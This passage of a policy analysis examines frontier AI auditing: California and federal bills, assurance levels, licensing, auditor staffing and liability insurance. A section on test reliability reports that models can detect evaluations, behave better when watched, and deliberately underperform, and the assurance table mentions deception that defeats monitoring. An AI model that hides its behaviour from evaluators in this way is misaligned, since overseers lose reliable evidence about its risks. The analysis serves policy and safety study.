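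| Deadline for the state | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029 |
| Must an auditor take part? | No | Yes, to sell or carry out the audits the law covers |
| Consequence of misconduct | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general or another authority |

Under the first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency approves "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise, methods and independence. It must also set procedures for withdrawing approval, for example from an organisation that misrepresents its findings or has poor cybersecurity. The company being assessed may pay the verifier at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

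A favourable assessment gives a developer limited legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, a verifier's audit of it under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer could cite the audit as evidence of reasonable care, and the victim could answer that the verifier tested an older version or missed an obvious danger.

This seems a sensible compromise. If a favourable audit were a complete defence, developers would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient verifier. But weak protection gives them less reason to pay for a voluntary assessment, particularly since an unfavourable report could help a victim prove negligence. Demand may have to come from insurers and large customers.

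AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors, but less selectively. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must provide specified information, declare that each audit followed the law, and avoid interests that would impair their independence. They cannot seek or accept a job with a client while working on its audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, giving more protection against auditors who write lenient reports in the hope of a job offer.

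The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the registration scheme to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. At a hearing that July, the Chamber of Commerce called registration premature because auditing standards did not yet exist, according to an AI-generated account in Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The objection has some merit, since a register can list auditors without showing that their methods work. SB 813's working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, are supposed to help develop the missing standards.

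### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would both require audits and license the auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of their earlier draft, the "Great American AI Act", which DLA Piper (2026) describes. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

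Under the bill, the federal government would license independent verification organisations, and the largest developers would have to undergo their assessments. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the bill, puts the threshold at $5 billion in revenue. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He explains that the verifier would judge whether a developer's framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk.

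That is a much more demanding question than the one auditors must answer in Illinois. A verifier could object to a rule that allowed the release of a model capable of half the attacks in a test, even if the developer had followed the rule. But it is difficult to decide what counts as adequate. Two competent verifiers might disagree, and a developer that can choose between them will probably prefer the one that accepts its framework.

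Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, sees competition between verifiers as a strength because each could improve its methods without waiting for Congress to change the law. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. Revocation would work well for common failures, because the government would soon see which verifiers were careless. It would be less useful for catastrophes, since a poor verifier could approve dangerous models for years before one caused a disaster. The government would therefore need to repeat some assessments itself.

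The bill's penalties would be larger than the states', with a maximum of $1 million per violation per day (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). For the hypothetical developer with $40 billion in revenue, one violation lasting 30 days would cost up to $30 million, so it would take seven such violations at once to exceed the assumed $200 million profit. A single violation lasting a year would cost up to $365 million, which is more than that profit.

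The secretary of commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". BillTrack50, which tracks legislation, reports that the power would cover development as well as release, so the secretary could act while a dangerous model was still being tested. PolicyRisk puts the penalties for disobeying an order at up to $10 million and ten years in prison. The fine alone might not deter a very large company, but the risk of prison could deter its executives.

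This emergency power would give the government a clearer tool than the export controls it used against Claude Fable 5. Its high threshold would also protect developers from orders based on vague fears. But few hazards are obviously imminent when first found. If a model had broken into two outside networks without causing much damage, for example, the commerce secretary could struggle to decide how much proof to require, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse.

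### Assigned evaluators and earlier access

Trahan's proposed revisions of November 2026 address two of these weaknesses. They provide for assigned evaluators, so a developer could not hire the most lenient one. The Gujarat experiment supports assigning evaluators, although it tested this only together with other changes.

The revisions would also add corrective orders for the many problems that are too serious to leave alone but do not justify an emergency suspension. In aviation, for example, the FAA insisted that Boeing move the wiring in the MAX. In AI, an order could similarly require a developer to improve its monitoring of agents during tests, and the developer would not have to stop all its other work while it complied.

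Senator Mark Warner's bill provides for access to a model 45 days before its release, while President Trump's June order set a voluntary period of 30 days. The extra two weeks would help evaluators most if their tests were already built, since a test like AISI's simulated company network can take months to build.

At the assumed profit of $200 million a month, a compulsory 45-day delay would cost a developer $300 million. The cost would be lower if evaluators could start while the developer was still finishing its safeguards, but they would then have to check whether later changes affected their results. If nobody can require a repair or delay the release after a bad result, early access may only give officials more time to prepare a warning.

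### Finding enough auditors

All these proposals need people who can evaluate frontier models, and developers can usually pay them more than auditors or governments can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, calls for California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. The bill's sponsors have recognised the problem too, since GAO would monitor whether there were enough licensed verifiers, according to PolicyRisk.

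The EU's shortage of notified bodies suggests that AI auditors could also be in short supply, but AI audits would start on a smaller scale. European certifiers received thousands of applications from device manufacturers, but only a few companies both train frontier models and earn billions of dollars. If ten such companies each needed a team of 20, they would need 200 auditors in total, about twice AISI's staff. Specialists are scarce, so finding that many would be difficult but not impossible. A legal requirement would also assure new auditing firms that they would have customers.

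But each audit would be much harder than checking a typical medical device, and models change far more often, so an annual audit could be out of date within weeks. Congress could start with a few tests that evaluators already know how to run and add others as methods improve. Requiring verifiers to fully assess every catastrophic risk at once would tempt them to certify things they cannot measure.

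### The advantage for large companies

Some opponents fear that safety rules will protect today's leading developers. A company with $40 billion in revenue can easily pay for auditors and lawyers, while the same expense might stop a start-up from competing. Large companies may also have the most influence over standards because they employ many of the people who know how the models work.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office answers that the FRONTIER Act bases its requirements on large investments in AI research, which leaves smaller companies free to develop new products. The state laws likewise apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This seems a good answer for ordinary start-ups, which would never reach the thresholds.

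A revenue threshold works less well for a small company with a dangerous model. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover them, but a developer might not know whether it applied until after training and testing the model. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, but a company can calculate it in advance.

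Fixed penalties favour the largest companies too. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just above the state threshold, but 0.0025% for one with revenue of $40 billion. A penalty based on revenue would treat them more equally. It would also make the largest developers take the law more seriously, which may be why a fixed sum was easier to pass.

### Replacing the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting. According to BillTrack50, states would keep their powers over matters such as consumer protection and the safety of minors. Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor, argues that uniform national standards are better than different rules in every state.

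The differences are small now. California, New York and Illinois use almost identical definitions, and a developer could publish one framework for all three. The sponsors' concern would be more serious if other states adopted conflicting tests or different rules for the same model. DLA Piper reports that Virginia is already studying its own system of independent verification.

Supporters of state laws worry about losing a second enforcer. If a federal agency were reluctant to act, as the FDA has been with compulsory recalls, a state could still sue a developer. The bill partly addresses this concern, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce its civil penalties. They would not have the commerce secretary's power to suspend a model, so the most urgent decisions would still depend on one administration.

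The states also offer a less drastic way to avoid duplication. California and New York can let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. Illinois goes further and can accept federal rules in place of its own, but only if they require independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois. A weak federal law would therefore not remove a stronger state duty.

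Illinois expects its first audits in 2028, while a new federal system would need officials, licensing rules and approved verifiers before it could assess anyone. If Congress cancelled the state duties as soon as it passed the federal law, developers could go for years without a compulsory audit. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement has begun.

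## Which lessons from other industries carry over to AI

Even with enough auditors, AI evaluation would have a problem that older industries mostly avoid, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An aircraft valve behaves the same way in a laboratory as in flight, provided the engineer reproduces the heat and pressure. Governments that want to copy licensing, inspection or insurance from other industries therefore need to know how much each of these measures depends on reliable tests.

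### Whether test results can justify a sanction

Suppose an engineer tests a valve n times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of that result is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on r of about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the valve fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and a regulator can compare that figure with a legal limit.

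The same calculation works for an AI model only if the model behaves in use as it did in the tests. Suppose a model takes forbidden actions in 5% of tasks when it does not detect a test and in 0.1% when it does, and it detects 80% of tests. Evaluators will measure a rate of

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%,

while the rate in ordinary use will be close to 5%. Running ten times as many tests would only make the wrong figure more precise.

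*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experimental evidence for this effect from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers observed more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. The bias can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

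It is harder to say what a model is detecting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models, partly to find out whether they recognised a test or only reacted to its format. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Rewriting the questions could fix a reaction to format, but it would not remove a general ability to recognise tests.

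Regulators also lack agreed pass marks for severe hazards. China has pass marks for harmful content, but the EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws leave developers to set their own thresholds.

A licence could still rest partly on such tests. A test that finds a dangerous capability is stronger evidence than one that doesn't. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network on all 12 attempts, which shows that it has the skill whether or not it detected the simulation. A regulator could reasonably refuse to allow its release without strong safeguards. A model that doesn't break in may have had too little time or computing power, or may have underperformed deliberately. Tests of how a model tends to behave are a weaker basis for a sanction, because a developer can blame the simulation for bad behaviour and a regulator can doubt good behaviour for the same reason.

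An authority can get firmer evidence about the safeguards around a model than about the model itself. It can check whether a test network has a route to the internet, or plant a simulated attack and time how long staff take to notice. These checks are closer to ordinary engineering, and they address the failure at Hugging Face, where OpenAI had not applied monitoring it already used for its public products.

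Regulators in older industries also approved products without perfect measurements. The FAA's forecast for the 737 MAX depended on a guess about how many pilots would respond correctly. Regulators can therefore license a product without knowing its exact failure rate, but they should not treat guesses like this one as measurements.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A three-week test and a three-year inspection can both end in a report of no serious problems. To distinguish them, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

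| Level | Typical work | What it could miss | Estimated readiness | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months testing one system, with a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible in January 2026 | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months of testing, with extensive documents and staff interviews | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
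| 3: high | Years of access to all models, relevant staff and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, including checks on computer hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

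Level 1 is clearly feasible now. Level 2 should be too if the forecast was right, but it depends on agreed methods and ways to protect trade secrets. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that current practice falls short of level 2. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, whereas a level 2 audit takes months, though they were examining one incident and not the whole company.

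Level 2 would help with models that can tell when they are being tested. The auditors would repeat some of the developer's own evaluations, use their access to the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and check that the model they examined was the one in use. But neither level 1 nor level 2 can reliably detect a determined fraud like PIP's.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Ten level 2 audits at $1 million each would cost about as much as CAISI's annual budget, and several frontier developers could pay for their own. Some of the paper's contributors work for auditing organisations, so they have an interest in demand for audits, though the paper openly describes what the lower levels would miss.

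A high level of assurance means that the auditor's conclusion is reliable, not that the developer is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are very poor, and the developer could still ignore that conclusion unless a law, a contract or a customer made it respond.

### What an authority would approve

The FDA's control over new medicines is a common model for licensing AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. A company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company can move to the next stage. Companies follow the regulator's testing rules because they need its approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because its standard is higher than their own.

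Carpenter and Ezell identify conditions that help this system work for medicines, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | One molecule | Developers and customers can keep modifying a model |
| Identifiable companies | A named sponsor for each drug | A few large developers, though cheaper methods could add many small ones |
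| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, in large trials | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | The regulator knows about the trials | Developers run many tests that outsiders never see |
| Detectable evasion | Doctors and insurers make unapproved drugs hard to sell | Very large training runs are visible to computing providers, but small or foreign ones may not be |

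Approval regulation fits AI best where a few companies need permission repeatedly. A drug company that wants its next product approved has a strong reason to be honest about the current one. A frontier developer that releases several models a year would have an even stronger reason, because a loss of trust would soon delay another release.

The comparison with drugs is weaker on the timing of harm. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but an AI model can cause harm before its release. Carpenter and Ezell note that thieves could steal a model before then, and the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a model that had not been released.

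Licensing could therefore begin before a model is released. The FDA regulates medicines before they go on sale, and a company needs its permission to test a new drug on people. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether AI developers should need approval for large training runs or for the data centres where regulated models are trained and stored. Since the 2026 breaches, there is also a good case for requiring permission to test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards reduced. This requirement would cover far less ordinary research than a rule for all training.

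Developers may also update AI products faster than an authority can review them. If a developer changes its product every week and each review takes 30 days, it will have made four more changes before the authority decides on the first. A new tool or a weaker filter can make even an unchanged model more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The authority could specify which tools and filters an approval covers, so that minor changes would need no review but access to a new tool might.

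An authority could also license the developer, much as the NRC licenses both reactors and the people who operate them. It would approve the company's system for testing and controlling changes, then inspect the company to check that staff follow it. This would be faster than reviewing every update, but the authority would have to rely more on the company's judgement, which is the main risk of delegated certification in aviation.

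Regulators could also approve an AI system provisionally and require further tests after release. The FDA's experience with this approach is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 follow-up commitments attached to drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of them. A provisional approval for AI would need to expire if the developer missed the deadline for its tests.

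Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of good risk measures the greatest obstacles, but they do not think either is permanent. They also offer some reassurance to countries that fear losing developers to places with weaker rules. European drug regulation was once laxer than American, but it became stricter over time instead of lowering American standards.

### Public or private evaluators

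If a government requires tests, it must decide who will run them. Stein and colleagues derived a three-step method for this decision from their nine case studies.

1. Decide how critical the audit is. It is more critical if the product could seriously harm outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if claims are expensive to verify, or if the auditor needs sensitive information.
2. Work out who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently, or could acquire them.
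3. Choose the type of auditor that suits the answers. Critical audits should go to a public body or an auditor it appoints, while a large volume of routine audits can go to private firms.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern national security or need deep access to a model. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks. This division seems sensible, but their method is based on what regulators do, not on what has worked. A public body can also appoint private experts for critical audits, which would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses its own auditor.

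To estimate how many staff a public body would need, the researchers counted the audit staff of several American regulators. They then scaled the numbers to the American generative AI industry, which had revenue of about $25 billion in 2024.

| Regulated activity | Public audit staff | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
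| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI remains risky and a few companies dominate it. They call their estimates rough, and revenue is a poor basis for them because if developers doubled their prices, the estimate would double without any more models to test. The estimate based on nuclear power is especially uncertain because it multiplies a team of about 40 by more than 30.

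They also asked 11 people with experience of AI audits how much work each kind would take. A governance audit might take one to three people a few weeks. If the risks are high, each of four demanding kinds of model test, including expert attempts to elicit dangerous behaviour, might take 10 to 100 people a month. All four would take 40 to 400 person-months per model, or 33 to 333 full-time staff for ten major models a year. The UK's AI Security Institute has about 100 staff, which is within that range, but they also do research.

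### When the damage exceeds what a developer can pay

Liability could reduce the number of public evaluators needed, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has its own reason to test, but Shavell showed that this reason weakens once the harm exceeds the developer's assets. A developer worth $10 billion loses the same amount whether its model causes $20 billion of damage or $50 billion. Suppose a system for quickly shutting down every copy of the model would reduce the damage from $50 billion to $20 billion. If such an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the system would save society an average of $30 million a year but save the developer nothing.

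Compulsory insurance could restore some of the incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, which insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part. If the law required that much cover in the example, the insurer's expected cost would be $20 million a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of an accident could reduce the premium by about $10 million. The shutdown system would still not lower the premium, because the insurer would pay $20 billion with or without it. Compulsory cover therefore encourages developers to prevent accidents but gives them little reason to limit the damage from the worst ones.

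The insurer would also need to estimate the chance of an accident, and it would have to rely on unreliable tests to do so. Many insurers seem to be moving away from AI risks instead. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for the American industry, introduced an optional exclusion for generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms from an ordinary business liability policy. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* shows that the exclusion's definition of generative AI includes models that write code.

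The insurer Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute", although Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses involving AI. By July, insurers were filing more of these exclusions with regulators. An expert quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected most kinds of business insurance to include some version of them, but said it was too early to know how broad they would be.

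Exclusions could eventually make AI safer. A hospital that loses its cover for AI errors has a new reason to ask its supplier for an independent audit. Insurers excluded many cyber risks from general policies before selling separate cyber insurance, and Fenwick thinks AI may follow the same path. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, and are more doubtful about the risks of developing frontier models, which are too uncertain to price well. Private insurance may therefore be less effective against the hazards that most worry governments.

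One of their proposals would have governments require their frontier AI suppliers to hold insurance that explicitly covers AI. This would be easier to introduce than a general law, but it would not apply to developers without government customers. A general requirement, like the one for American nuclear operators, would include those developers. It would also let insurers stop a developer from operating by refusing to cover it, so the government would need to decide what happens when no insurer will offer a policy.

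Courts can also enforce safety practices that no statute requires. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could find a developer negligent for skipping a cheap and effective test, even if its competitors skipped it. Better evaluation methods could therefore raise the legal standard of care without a new law.

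### Tests first or powers first

Those who want to develop evaluation before enforcement worry that bad tests will become binding. If a law names a particular hacking test, developers may have to keep passing it long after researchers find that models can recognise it. Companies would spend money on the wrong safeguards, and the public would trust a certificate that was weak evidence of safety.

The history of American drug regulation partly supports this view. Carpenter and Ezell recount that the 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act gave the government no veto over new medicines. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and after 1962 it also required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The rules became stricter as pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials improved.

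But the 1906 act allowed officials to inspect drugs already on sale and remove them from the market. The United States therefore had enforcement decades before modern drug trials, although the power to approve new products came later. Carpenter and Ezell also argue that regulators' ability to set testing rules depends heavily on their power to refuse approval. Because the ability to evaluate products comes partly from enforcement, a country that creates no enforcement powers until good tests exist may delay the development of those tests.

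Evaluators' need for access to companies' information is the strongest reason to create some legal powers early. Evaluators improve their methods by studying real products and failures, and companies have reasons to withhold both. Stein and colleagues found that regulators in several industries, including aviation and health care, used what they learned from continued access to write standard guidelines, and could later leave more of the auditing to private firms. The EU's AI Office turned to its legal powers when voluntary documents proved insufficient.

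AI regulators also have less time than medicines regulators had. Proof that a drug worked became compulsory only 56 years after the 1906 act, and crises prompted some of the changes in between. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning may be a poor approach to catastrophic risks, because a country might not recover from the accident it needed to learn from.

The two sides disagree less if each power is considered separately, because some powers need much better tests than others.

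| Power | What the evidence must show | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Demand access and incident reports | Very little in advance | Paperwork and a risk of leaks |
| Order a repair | A specific fault that others can reproduce | An unnecessary repair |
| Block a release | A severe danger without adequate safeguards | Delay to a useful product |
| Certify a model as safe | That the tests would have revealed any serious danger | False confidence and possibly a disaster |

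Concern about bad tests is a good reason to delay certification and to be careful about blocking releases, but a weak reason to delay access, incident reports or orders to fix a demonstrated fault. Governments could introduce those powers now and use the resulting information to develop the tests needed for stronger powers.

An inexperienced authority can do harm even with limited powers, as may have happened with the export order on Claude Fable 5. An authority should therefore have to describe the fault, let the developer respond and withdraw an order that turns out to be mistaken.

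A law can also require tests without listing them. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body to set standards for AI auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could replace a discredited test much faster than a legislature could and pay specialists more than a government agency can. AI companies would have a strong interest in influencing it, so Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.
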